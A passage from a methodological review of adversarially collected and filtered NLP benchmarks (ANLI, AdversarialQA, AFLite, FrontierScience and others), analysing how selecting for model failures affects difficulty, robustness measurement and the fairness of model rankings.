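The selection formula treats p(x) as fixed, but writers who watch a model's answers will adjust what they write. Kaushik and colleagues separated the effect of selection from the effect of this adjustment with a randomised experiment in question answering. They assigned some crowd workers to fool BERT and others to write questions with no model present. Both groups worked from the same pool of passages for the same base pay. For each passage on which somebody had fooled BERT, the researchers took the successful questions, an equal number drawn at random from all attempts to fool it, and an equal number from the group with no model. RoBERTa, trained on the original data, then answered all three sets.

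| Questions | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 73.5 | 80.5 |
| New questions, no model to fool | 32.7 | 50.1 |
| Random sample of attempts to fool BERT | 28.6 | 44.5 |
| Only the attempts that fooled BERT | 7.3 | 16.7 |

Exact match falls by 66.2 points from the first row to the last. Replacing the original questions with new ones accounts for 40.8 of these points, the intention to fool BERT for 4.1, and the removal of failed attempts for 21.3. On F1, the three parts are 30.4, 5.6 and 27.8 points. The largest drop on both metrics therefore comes from replacing the questions, which involves no adversary. Removing failed attempts also lowered RoBERTa's scores far more than the intention to fool BERT did, even though the questions were selected against BERT.

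These shares won't carry over exactly to ANLI. The choice of passages already introduces some selection into the second and third rows. The workers wrote five questions per passage and earned a bonus for each success, whereas ANLI's writers could keep trying on the same passage. That gave ANLI's writers more chances to learn what the model gets wrong, so the motive may matter more in ANLI than it did here.

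### What else changes from one ANLI round to the next

Too much changed between rounds 1 and 2, including the target model, its training data, the pay and the number of tries, for anyone to say why the verified model error rate fell. Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare, and the Wikipedia part of round 3 serves as a partial control for the change of text:

| Collection | Verified model error rate |
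|---|---|
| Round 2, all Wikipedia | 8.07% |
| Round 3, Wikipedia part | 6.92% |
| Round 3, other sources (calculated from the totals) | about 9.0% |
| Round 3 overall | 8.60% |

Both parts of round 3 used the same target models, so the gap of about 2 points between them roughly measures how much the change of source helped the writers.

The control can't show why the Wikipedia rate fell. The round 3 targets had trained on 45,460 more adversarially written examples, but other NLI data might have lowered the rate as much. The writers may have changed too. On Wikipedia passages they needed more tries than in round 2 but slightly less time per verified error (337 seconds against 355), so they were apparently working faster, perhaps from practice. More skilled writers would hide some of the model's improvement.

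The control is also of little use for the frozen test sets. Only 200 of the 1,200 test examples in round 3 come from Wikipedia, so a score of 40% on them has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. When a model scores lower on round 3 than on round 2, the cause could be the stronger target, the new genres, or the writers' different tactics.

Those tactics depend partly on the target. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) tagged the development examples by type and compared various models' performance on each type. The RoBERTa model from round 3 was the best overall but had most trouble with examples containing spelling errors and similar flaws, which a small BERT model handled reasonably well in rounds 2 and 3. The paper suggests that a target's weaknesses influence which kinds of examples writers learn to use, and recommends collecting examples against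 more varied groups of models. That would make the selection depend less on any one model, but the test set would still consist of examples that models got wrong.

### Natural shifts, where nobody selects for failure

Test sets with natural distribution shift include questions that models answer correctly as well as ones they get wrong. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built four new test sets for SQuAD, each with about 8,000 to 10,000 questions. One used Wikipedia, as SQuAD does, and the others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers followed the original procedure closely, using the same instructions and worker qualifications and passages of matching length. They then tested on these sets more than 100 models that other groups had submitted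 to the SQuAD leaderboard.

On the new Wikipedia questions, the models lost only about 1.5 points of F1 on average, so repeating the procedure had little effect on its own. They lost 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Since the rest of the procedure stayed the same, the change of text caused these losses.

The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500. Their F1 fell by 0.1 points on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon, so the new questions were barely harder for people. The human comparison is less clean for ANLI, because its verification step removes the pairs on which other people disagreed with the writer, and human performance on the remaining pairs is bound to look good.

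It isn't clear what made Reddit and Amazon hard for the models. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets had a different mix of answer types, such as names and numbers. On Reddit, that mix predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, far less than the 14.0 they observed. Differences in sentence structure predicted a loss of only 1.9 points, and the kinds of reasoning required explained almost none of the drop.

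Despite these losses, a model's SQuAD score predicted its score on the new sets well. R², the share of the variation in the new scores that a straight-line fit to the SQuAD scores accounts for, was 0.97 for the New York Times, 0.90 for Reddit and 0.89 for Amazon. Each extra point on SQuAD came with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon reviews. BiDAF, an older model, lost 21.0 points there, while one of the best XLNet models lost 9.2.

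The researchers also tested the same models on AddSent, an automatic attack from 2017. It generates up to five distracting sentences for each passage, crowd workers remove the faulty ones, and the attack appends the one that lowers the model's score most. Scores under attack were again roughly linear in SQuAD scores, but R² was only about 0.73. For a milder version, which picks one of the sentences at random without querying the model, R² was 0.79. SQuAD scores therefore predicted performance under attack less well than performance on a new source.

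AddSent differs from adversarial data collection in that a program writes its sentences and selects them afresh for each model, whereas ANLI tests every model on examples that the same few target models got wrong. There is still good reason to expect wide scatter on ANLI too, because a model's score there depends on how much its errors overlap with the targets' errors as well as on its general ability.

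Newer language models show a similar pattern when the questions change but aren't chosen because models fail them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) systematically paraphrased the questions of established benchmarks. Scores dropped significantly, but the models' ranking stayed relatively stable.

### Effective robustness

Better models tend to do better everywhere, so a high score on shifted data isn't enough to show that a model is unusually robust. Effective robustness is the accuracy that remains after subtracting what the model's in-distribution accuracy predicts:

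effective robustness of g = A_new(g) − t(A_old(g))

Here A_old is g's score on the distribution it trained on, A_new is its score on the new one, and t is a trend line that researchers fit to a group of ordinary models. If models that score 90% on the old data usually score 75% on the new, one that scores 90% on the old and 80% on the new has an effective robustness of 5 points. In Miller's study, two XLNet models scored almost the same on SQuAD (95.1 and 94.9) but 81.7 and 85.7 on Amazon reviews, so the second has higher effective robustness.

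Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied the measure to more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the old distribution and the average over 15 other question-answering datasets as the new one. They fitted the trend line to models that were fully fine-tuned on SQuAD's training set, meaning that all their parameters were updated. Almost every model scored lower on the other datasets than on SQuAD.

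Fully fine-tuned models lay close to one trend whatever their architecture, and size had no strong relation to effective robustness. Two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, made no noticeable difference. The exceptions to the trend were mostly models that had learned less from SQuAD. Some received only instructions (zero-shot) or a few solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning), with no updates to their parameters, and these lay well above the trend. The best in-context model did about as well on the other datasets as the best SQuAD model, despite scoring more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. Fine-tuning GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 improved their SQuAD scores but reduced their effective robustness. Much of what a model gains from fine-tuning seems to be specific to the dataset.

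Awadalla and colleagues describe all of these shifts as natural, meaning that nobody altered existing examples. One of the 15 datasets, DROP, fits the label poorly because, as Kaushik and colleagues point out, its crowd workers could submit only questions that existing models answered incorrectly. DROP was also one of three datasets on which the models departed from the usual trend. As models' SQuAD scores increased, their DROP scores rose slowly until about 70 F1 on SQuAD and quickly after that. Adversarial selection is only one possible reason, since DROP also requires arithmetic and similar reasoning.

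Effective robustness is hard to interpret on a test set of one model's failures. In the example with 1,000 items, f and g both had an in-distribution accuracy of 90%, but on f's failures f scored 0% and g scored anywhere from 40% to 90%. f would count as extremely fragile under the formula. But because the test set contains only items f got wrong, f would score 0% however robust it was to a change of topic or source. Models related to f would also score lower for this reason, though the effect would be smaller.

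### ANLI as an out-of-distribution test

Several robustness suites nonetheless include ANLI. One is BOSS, which Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* from 20 datasets across five tasks. For each task, models are trained on one large dataset and tested on three others. The researchers thought earlier suites were too easy and looked for test sets on which a model's performance drops sharply. ANLI was therefore selected for difficulty twice, first when its examples were collected and again when the dataset was chosen for BOSS.

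For NLI, the training set is MNLI. The other two test sets are ContractNLI, which uses legal contracts as premises, and WANLI, which crowd workers wrote together with a language model. The first two rows below show T5, a pretrained language model, and the last two show OpenAI models that received only instructions.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, fine-tuned on MNLI | 89.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 63.3 |
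| T5-3B, fine-tuned on MNLI | 90.6 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 65.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 69.7 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 52.2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 68.8 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 49.0 |

T5-base scores 53 points lower on ANLI than on MNLI, barely above guessing. It does almost as badly on ContractNLI, where nobody chose examples because a model got them wrong. In question answering, a T5-base model with an F1 of 93.1 on SQuAD scored 51.2 on AdversarialQA (the *Beat the AI* questions) and 37.5 on SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results. Natural shifts can therefore lower scores as much as adversarial ones, so the size of a drop does not indicate its cause.

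The low ANLI scores probably reflect both unfamiliarity and difficulty. Text-davinci-003 scored 20 points below T5-base on MNLI but 12 points above it on ANLI, so fine-tuning on MNLI evidently taught T5-base things that did not help on ANLI. But text-davinci-003 also scored 21 points lower on ANLI than on MNLI, even though it had not been fine-tuned on MNLI for this test, which suggests that ANLI is harder in itself. The comparison is rough because the models differ greatly in size and OpenAI did not disclose its models' training data.

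A more direct check is to train a model on the new distribution, which should close the gap if unfamiliarity is the whole problem. In Nie's experiments, RoBERTa scored 32.8% on ANLI after training on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, and 53.7% once ANLI's own training data were added, compared with about 91% on MNLI. The added data thus closed 21 points of a 58-point gap. This doesn't separate the causes completely, because ANLI's training set includes many failed attacks and so has a different distribution from its test set.

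Some of the remaining gap may come from error overlap. RoBERTa, the target in two of the three rounds, scored 31.1% on ANLI after training on SNLI and MNLI. T5-base, which was never a target, scored 36.2% despite scoring slightly lower on MNLI (89.4% against 90.8%). The ANLI difference is small and the training data weren't identical, but it is in the direction the formula predicts.

Yuan and colleagues also found a V-shaped relation between MNLI and ANLI scores. As models improved on MNLI, they first got worse on ANLI and improved only later. The researchers attribute this to shortcut cues, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which middling models rely on and stronger ones learn to ignore. Error overlap would produce the same shape. A very weak model guesses and gets about a third of the answers right, a middling one makes the mistakes that BERT and RoBERTa made, and a strong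 one makes few mistakes. The two explanations are compatible, because shortcut cues are a likely reason for models to share errors.

A low ANLI score is therefore weak evidence that a model is sensitive to distribution shift. Stronger evidence would require a comparison with hypotheses by the same writers that weren't selected for fooling a model, like the comparison Kaushik's team made for question answering. The ANLI hypotheses that failed to fool the model could in principle provide this comparison, but nobody verified their labels.

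Papers differ on what ANLI tests. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) uses round 3 to measure adversarial robustness and different datasets for out-of-distribution robustness, while *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes ANLI as a frequently used out-of-distribution benchmark. *A Rose by Any Other Name* uses all three rounds as out-of-distribution data for BERT and RoBERTa, the same model families that served as targets. This overlap is less of a problem when comparing two ways of training the same model, as the paper does, because both versions should overlap with the targets to a similar degree.

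It is uncertain whether such tests are out of distribution for large language models. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its out-of-distribution test sets are new to the models. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) defends the continued use of robustness tests but argues that researchers can learn little more from some popular pairings of training and test sets. Yuan and colleagues believe that the only shift anyone can confirm for these models is a shift in time, which means testing them on data released after their training data ends. ANLI came out in 2019, so it fails that condition for any current model.

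## Whether the scores compare models fairly

An adversarial test set may not compare models fairly, because it contains only examples that one model, the target, got wrong. If models with the same design or pretraining as the target tend to make the same mistakes, they will score lower than unrelated models that do the task equally well.

The idea that related models share more mistakes needs testing. A low score for a relative of the target is weak evidence for it, because models also share errors when some items are hard for every model, as the error-overlap formula showed. The evidence is stronger if model A beats model B on items collected against B but loses that lead on items collected against A.

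A test should expose weaknesses that related models share, but it should expose other models' weaknesses too. In the earlier example, two equally accurate models each made 100 errors, 60 of which they shared. The model whose failures made up the test set scored 0%, and the other scored 40%. A test set made of the second model's failures would reverse these scores.

### BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on ANLI

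ANLI allows a rough version of this check, because BERT was the target in round 1 and RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3, while XLNet was never a target. Nie and colleagues trained all three on the same data (SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all of ANLI). The table shows the differences in their accuracy in percentage points.

| Comparison | MNLI, same genres | Round 1 (target BERT) | Round 2 (target RoBERTa) | Round 3 (target RoBERTa) |
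|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa minus BERT | +5.0 | +16.4 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| XLNet minus BERT | +3.6 | +10.2 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| XLNet minus RoBERTa | −1.4 | −6.2 | +1.8 | +3.9 |

RoBERTa beats BERT by 5 points on MNLI and by 16 on round 1, but the two are nearly level on the two later rounds, where RoBERTa was the target. XLNet is slightly behind RoBERTa on MNLI but ahead of it on both later rounds. We would expect this pattern if the later rounds penalise RoBERTa in particular.

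Chance is unlikely to explain why RoBERTa's lead over BERT shrinks from 5 points on MNLI to 0.8 points on Rounds 2 and 3. These rounds have 2,200 test examples between them, so the difference between two models' scores has a margin of error of about 3 points. XLNet leads RoBERTa by about 3 points, which is roughly the largest gap that chance is likely to produce.

The later rounds are also very hard, and RoBERTa barely beats its hypothesis-only version on them. If that difficulty were pushing all the models' scores together near the bottom, XLNet's lead over BERT should have shrunk as well, but it is about as large as on MNLI.

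BERT's large deficit on round 1 is weaker evidence of bias against it, because a harder test can widen the gaps between models without being biased against any of them. The gap between XLNet and RoBERTa also grew on that round, from 1.4 to 6.2 points, although neither was its target.

Nie and colleagues write that BERT and XLNet outperform the RoBERTa targets on rounds 2 and 3. That comparison is unfair to RoBERTa because the targets had not trained on the round they were used to collect, whereas the BERT and XLNet models had trained on all three rounds. With equal training data, RoBERTa scores slightly higher than BERT.

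### Transfer between three target models

The *Beat the AI* questions are better suited to this check, because the three collections differ in little except which model the writers had to fool. The table shows F1 on each test set for models that Bartolo and colleagues trained only on SQuAD. Each figure is an average over ten newly trained copies of a model, so none is close to zero merely because the questions were written to fool that exact copy.

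| Answered by | SQuAD | Questions against BiDAF | Questions against BERT | Questions against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | not tested | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Much of the difficulty transfers from one model to another. On questions that fooled BiDAF, by far the weakest of the three models, BERT scores 26 points lower than on SQuAD and RoBERTa 22 points lower. BiDAF does worse on questions collected against BERT or RoBERTa than on those collected against BiDAF, which suggests that difficulty doesn't depend only on how closely a model resembles the target.

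Whether BERT or RoBERTa scores higher depends on the target, the model that the questions were written against. RoBERTa leads by 7.6 points on the questions written against BERT and trails by 2.2 on those written against RoBERTa, a swing of nearly 10 points. BERT scores 32 points lower on the RoBERTa questions than on the BiDAF questions. So the target's strength affects scores much more than a model's resemblance to the target does, but resemblance can still reorder two models of similar ability.

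More training data reduced this effect but did not remove it. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on the BERT questions (65.1 against 62.2), and BERT scored higher on the RoBERTa questions (54.2 against 52.7). Bartolo and colleagues suggest that each class of model may have its own weaknesses.

### How AFLite filters a dataset

Two or three targets are too few to establish a general pattern, and collecting a new set of human-written questions for each of a dozen more would be very expensive. Adversarial filtering is much cheaper because an algorithm selects hard examples from an existing pool. SWAG and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice datasets, used an early form of it to pick their machine-written wrong answers. A later version, AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering"), needs no machine-written answers and does not retrain the large model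 at every step. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite and used it to filter a set of commonsense problems. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) then studied it in detail.

AFLite starts by training a pretrained model, here called the filtering model, on a small sample of the data, which is then set aside. The filtering model turns every other example into a list of numbers that represents its content. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

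1. It splits the remaining examples at random many times. For each split, it trains a simple linear classifier on one part and uses it to predict the labels of the other part.
2. It gives each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
3. It removes the most predictable examples, up to a fixed number, provided their scores reach a threshold such as 0.75.
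4. It stops when too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Unlike an adversarially collected dataset, the filtered dataset contains no newly written examples, and a fully trained filtering model can still get many of the remaining examples right because it is more capable than the linear classifiers.

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI separately with ESIM (an older network without large-scale pretraining), BERT and RoBERTa, then trained and tested models on each filtered version. Accuracies are in percent.

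| Answered by | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The order of the models stays the same, but the margins depend on the filter. RoBERTa leads BERT by 4.2 points after filtering with ESIM, by 9.6 after filtering with BERT and by 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa. BERT's lead over ESIM is likewise largest, at 13.2 points, after filtering with ESIM. Only a small part of each fall in accuracy comes from having less training data. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random sample as small as the smallest filtered set.

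People also did worse on the filtered data, scoring about 10 points lower on the version filtered with RoBERTa. Le Bras and colleagues concede that removing examples with shortcut cues may also remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

### Eighteen filtering models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the most systematic test of fairness. The researchers used 18 pretrained models from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. They used each model in turn as the filter, then tested all 18 on the resulting set. They did this for MNLI, SNLI, and two datasets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

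Phang and colleagues filtered only the evaluation data. They trained the linear classifiers on ordinary training examples and removed an evaluation example if at least 75% of the classifiers predicted its label correctly. They trained the models under test on the full training sets, so the models' scores, unlike those from Le Bras's experiment, don't mix the effect of a harder test with that of different training data. All results are averages over three training runs and three filtering runs.

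Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for all 18 models. Most of them scored between 80% and 91% on the full MNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the large version of DeBERTa v3, the strongest of the 18. On the commonsense datasets, most models stayed well above chance even after the strongest filter. Phang and colleagues suspect that these tasks were already harder for the models, so the linear classifiers had fewer easy examples to remove.

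The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. On the two NLI datasets, strong filters scrambled the order, even when the filtering model's own results were excluded. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, models that did better on the unfiltered data still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied by filter.

The rankings could be this unstable even if the filters were unbiased. Phang and colleagues point out that a strong filter leaves mostly examples on which every model is close to guessing, so the order depends on chance. After the strongest filters, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on the NLI datasets. Neighbouring models in the ranking were therefore only about 0.6 points apart on average, and a few lucky guesses could move a model several places.

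When each of the 18 models was tested on data it had filtered itself, almost all fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Chance can't explain this pattern. If the ranking were changing by chance, the top models would tend to fall, but those in the middle would rise about as often as they fell, and the weakest could only rise. Each tested model was also trained separately from the copy used as a filter, so the penalty must come largely from the pretrained model the two shared.

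### Examples on which people disagree

Strong filters also select examples whose labels are doubtful. Five people labelled each MNLI and SNLI evaluation example, and the majority label counted as correct. Phang and colleagues measured how much these annotators agreed on the examples that remained after filtering.

| Filtering model | Its accuracy on full MNLI | Agreement on remaining MNLI examples | Agreement on remaining SNLI examples |
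|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | n/a | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| MiniBERTa, smallest version | 60.2% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Large | 85.5% | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3, large | 90.8% | 73.2% | 73.2% |

At 88.5% agreement, about 4.4 of the five annotators chose the same label on average, compared with about 3.7 at 73.2%. Many of the remaining examples must therefore have split the annotators three to two, so their "correct" answers, like those of the contested pairs discussed earlier, depend partly on luck.

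It isn't clear whether these examples are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure for them. They propose collecting more labels for each contested example and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers.

This problem is probably smaller in ANLI, whose verifiers had to confirm each test label. AFLite has no such check.

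### Phang's tests on ANLI and AdversarialQA

Phang and colleagues ran a smaller version of their study on examples that people had written to fool a model. They trained the models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI's development sets. About half of the models performed at chance on round 1, and most did on rounds 2 and 3, with only the largest DeBERTa models clearly above chance. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on rounds 2 and 3.

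These RoBERTa models were fine-tuned on different data from the ones that ANLI's writers had attacked, but they still scored below chance. This suggests that some of the weaknesses the writers found came from RoBERTa's pretraining.

On AdversarialQA (the *Beat the AI* questions), nearly all models trained on SQuAD scored above 20 F1, and all of them scored lower when the questions were written to fool a stronger target model. Phang and colleagues again saw signs of an extra penalty for the target itself.

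They caution that these results don't support strong conclusions about adversarial collection. Of the 18 models, only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large were targets of these datasets, and neither is among the strongest filters, which distorted the rankings most. The evidence that models related to the target are penalized is therefore good for filtering, but suggestive for human-written examples from ANLI and *Beat the AI*. It is still unknown how much adversarial collection destabilizes the rankings of other models.

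### Questions selected against large language models

Phang's study left out GPT-3 and similar models. Several newer benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, used large language models to screen out questions that were too easy, which raises the same concern about whether the scores compare models fairly.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of science problems that OpenAI commissioned from olympiad medallists and researchers. The writers had to change or drop any draft problems that internal OpenAI models solved, so Wang and colleagues expect the benchmark to be biased against these models. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest on the olympiad problems, with 77% to Google's Gemini 3 Pro's 76%.

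GPT-5.2's first place doesn't rule out the bias, because the model might have led by more on unscreened problems. With 100 olympiad problems in the published set, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about 8 points. A bias of a few points either way could easily determine which model comes first.

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) at Google made each of the 23 reasoning tasks in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on it. They adjusted whole tasks and didn't discard the questions that the models got right, so the benchmark disadvantages models related to Gemini less than a set of Gemini's failures would. But they sometimes changed a task to block the method a reference model used to solve it. For example, making logical expressions longer had no effect on one model, because it treated them as Python code and evaluated them directly. The replacement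 task includes statements in words, which can't be run as code.

Selection can also favour the models that do the screening. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, keeps a harmful question only if models from at least two of five families refuse to answer it. Refusing is the desired response, so these families start with an advantage. Their models scored higher than three models from other families, but the paper attributes this to the strength of the Claude and GPT models among them. The two explanations are hard to separate with only three models for comparison.

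*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) looks for a similar advantage in problems that language models write. It compares how the GPT, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA families do on problems generated by their own family and finds differences close to zero. It also reports that no family came first on its own problems, but this is weak support because it would happen about 32% of the time if first place on each set of problems went to one of the four families at random. The result also covers only models that write questions, and a test made of a model's failures could still be unfair to that model even if the questions it writes are fair.

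### Possible remedies

The most commonly proposed remedy is to use several different target models. Nie's team and Bartolo's both recommend this, and Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models. ANLI's later rounds used several RoBERTa models as targets, which protected against the quirks of any one copy but not against weaknesses common to RoBERTa.

Using several target models reduces the penalty for being a target but doesn't remove it. Suppose each target supplies an equal share of the test set, and any two models have 60% of their errors in common. A model that was never a target then scores 40%. If there is only one target, it scores 0%. With two targets, each scores 20%, and with ten, each scores 36%. If writers had to fool all the targets at once, every target would score 0%. Phang and colleagues add that using many models makes filtering much more expensive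 and doesn't reduce the surplus of contested examples.

Another option is to leave the target's family out of the comparison. Phang and colleagues rightly advise against judging how hard a dataset is by the target's own score, but applying the same rule to rankings has two drawbacks. The target is usually one of the best models available, so it is often the one people most want to compare. It is also unclear where a family ends, since models with different names may have similar designs or share much of their training text.

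Reporting adversarial and ordinary scores side by side takes little effort and makes suspicious reversals in ranking easy to see. For example, RoBERTa beats XLNet on MNLI but trails it on ANLI's later rounds, which gives readers reason to ask which model the annotators were trying to fool. The two scores still can't show which model is better, because shortcut cues inflate the MNLI score.

The best test set for comparing two models is one collected against a third model unrelated to either. The *Beat the AI* questions written against BiDAF come close to this for BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa leads by 3.8 points on those questions, which is a fairer estimate of the difference between them than its 7.6-point lead on BERT's failures or its 2.2-point deficit on its own failures.

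## What abilities the hard examples test

A low score on an adversarial test set shows that a model lacks a particular ability, such as reasoning about numbers, only if the examples require that ability and their labels are correct. The conclusion also depends on which examples the selection process left out.

### Types of inference in ANLI

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela sorted ANLI's 3,200 development examples by the kind of inference a person needs to reach the label. One linguist did the tagging, which took several hundred hours. The scheme has 40 tags on up to four levels. An example gets a tag only if the phenomenon it names helps to decide the label, so a hypothesis doesn't count as numerical just because it contains a number. The table gives the percentage of each round's examples that have each top-level tag.

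| Type | What the label depends on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | numbers, dates, ages, counting | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic | word meaning, negation, comparison, conjunctions, idioms | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Reference | who or what an expression refers to, names, family relations | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Tricky | rearranged syntax, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
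| Reasoning | outside facts, plausibility, parts and wholes | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Error | (the linguist disagreed with the label) | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The percentages for the five inference types add up to between 185% and 201% per round, so the average example involves about two types. One passage describes an Indian politician as the elder brother of a noted novelist. The hypothesis is that the politician has a brother who was both a novelist and a politician, which is neutral because the passage doesn't mention whether the novelist was also a politician. The linguist tagged this example as basic, tricky and reasoning. If a model gets it wrong, the tags don't show which of the three types caused the error.

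A second linguist tagged 200 of the examples. The two agreed on 92% of decisions about top-level tags and 75% of decisions about lower-level ones. Williams and colleagues compare these figures with a chance rate of 50%, but that rate applies only to tags that fit about half of all examples. If two people each gave a tag to a random 5% of examples, they would agree about 90% of the time, because both would usually leave it off. The top-level results are therefore fairly reliable, but results for rarer tags call for more caution.

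Numerical examples fell by half between rounds 1 and 3. It would be natural to conclude that the models had learned to handle numbers, and Williams and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the small drop in round 2. That drop is within sampling error, however, and the large one in round 3 comes from the change of text. The linguist tagged 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples as numerical, compared with 17.2% of those from news, 10.5% from how-to guides and 3.5% from fiction. From these figures one can work out that about 40% of the Wikipedia examples in round 3 are numerical, the same share as in round 1. Writers evidently kept fooling the models with numbers when the passage supplied them. (The original ANLI paper, which tagged a smaller sample, gives both 10% and 17% for round 3.)

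The share of Basic examples rose by about 10 percentage points between rounds 1 and 2, too much to be chance, although both rounds used Wikipedia. Either the writers' tactics or the target model's weaknesses had changed. It's impossible to tell which from the tags, because a type's share of the development set depends both on how often writers tried it and on how often it worked, and nobody tagged the failed attempts. For the same reason, the large share of reasoning examples doesn't prove that reasoning is hardest for models.

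The probability a model gives the correct label is a better guide to difficulty. On the full development set, a RoBERTa target from round 3 gave the correct label a probability of 52% on numerical examples, 45% on tricky and reasoning examples, 44% on basic ones and 41% on reference. Williams and colleagues conclude that reference is the hardest type for all models, though they later call reasoning the hardest. In their figures, reference is hardest for this model and two smaller RoBERTa models, but two of the BERT models did worse on tricky and numerical examples than on reference.

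These averages combine rounds with very different results. On numerical examples, the same RoBERTa model gave the correct label 72% of the time in round 1, 50% in round 2 and 20% in round 3. Training on data from rounds 1 and 2 helped it in those rounds, while round 3 contains only examples that it or a near-identical model had got wrong. The 20% is therefore mostly a result of this selection and is a poor measure of how well the model handles numbers in general.

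Sometimes the label depends on something other than the named ability. One passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film of the same name, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The label is entailment because the writer was working in 2019. A model that subtracts correctly but assumes a different year will get it wrong. Examples that require outside facts, such as the current year, were among the harder reasoning examples for the round 3 model, and those with debatable claims were the hardest.

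### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a set of failures is a poor measure of ability even if every label is right. They call the method "adversarial filtering", a term they use for human collection like ANLI's as well as for algorithms. Their argument has four steps:

1. A benchmark is useful only if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task.
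2. To provide that evidence, it must cover the full range of language and skills that the task involves.
3. Keeping only a target model's failures can remove skills that the task requires but the target has already mastered.
4. The remaining examples cluster around the target's weak points, so a higher score may not mean that a model is better at the task.

The size of this distortion is easy to calculate. If skill k makes up a share s(k) of everything the writers produce, and the target's error rate is e(k) on that skill and e overall, then

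share of skill k in the test set = s(k) · e(k) / e

Suppose that 90% of examples need a common skill, on which the target model is 98% accurate, and 10% need a rare skill, on which it is 50% accurate. The target gets 6.8% of all examples wrong. If the adversarial test set consists of those errors, 74% of it needs the rare skill. Suppose also that two new models make errors that are independent of the target's within each skill. Model A is 98% accurate on the common skill and 60% on the rare one, while model B is 90% and 70% accurate. Model A is more accurate on the task as a whole, at 94% to B's 88%, but B scores higher on the adversarial test set, at 75% to A's 70%.

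Bowman and Dahl add that testing models on examples collected to fool a particular target model gives researchers a reason to build models that are different but not better. A model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the target, or just by making different errors that the test set doesn't cover. They imagine a researcher pretraining a model only on text that the target wasn't pretrained on, so that the two models don't make the same odd mistakes.

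As for the third step, none of ANLI's five inference types disappeared, and each still accounts for at least a fifth of round 3. Losses at a finer level are still possible. For instance, examples about containment (October is in autumn, Germany is in Europe) became half as common between rounds 1 and 3, though the new sources may be responsible. Some of ANLI's skew also comes from its passages rather than from selection. Nie and colleagues found numbers in 30% of round 1 hypotheses, compared with about 8% in MNLI, but 72% of the round 1 passages also contain numbers.

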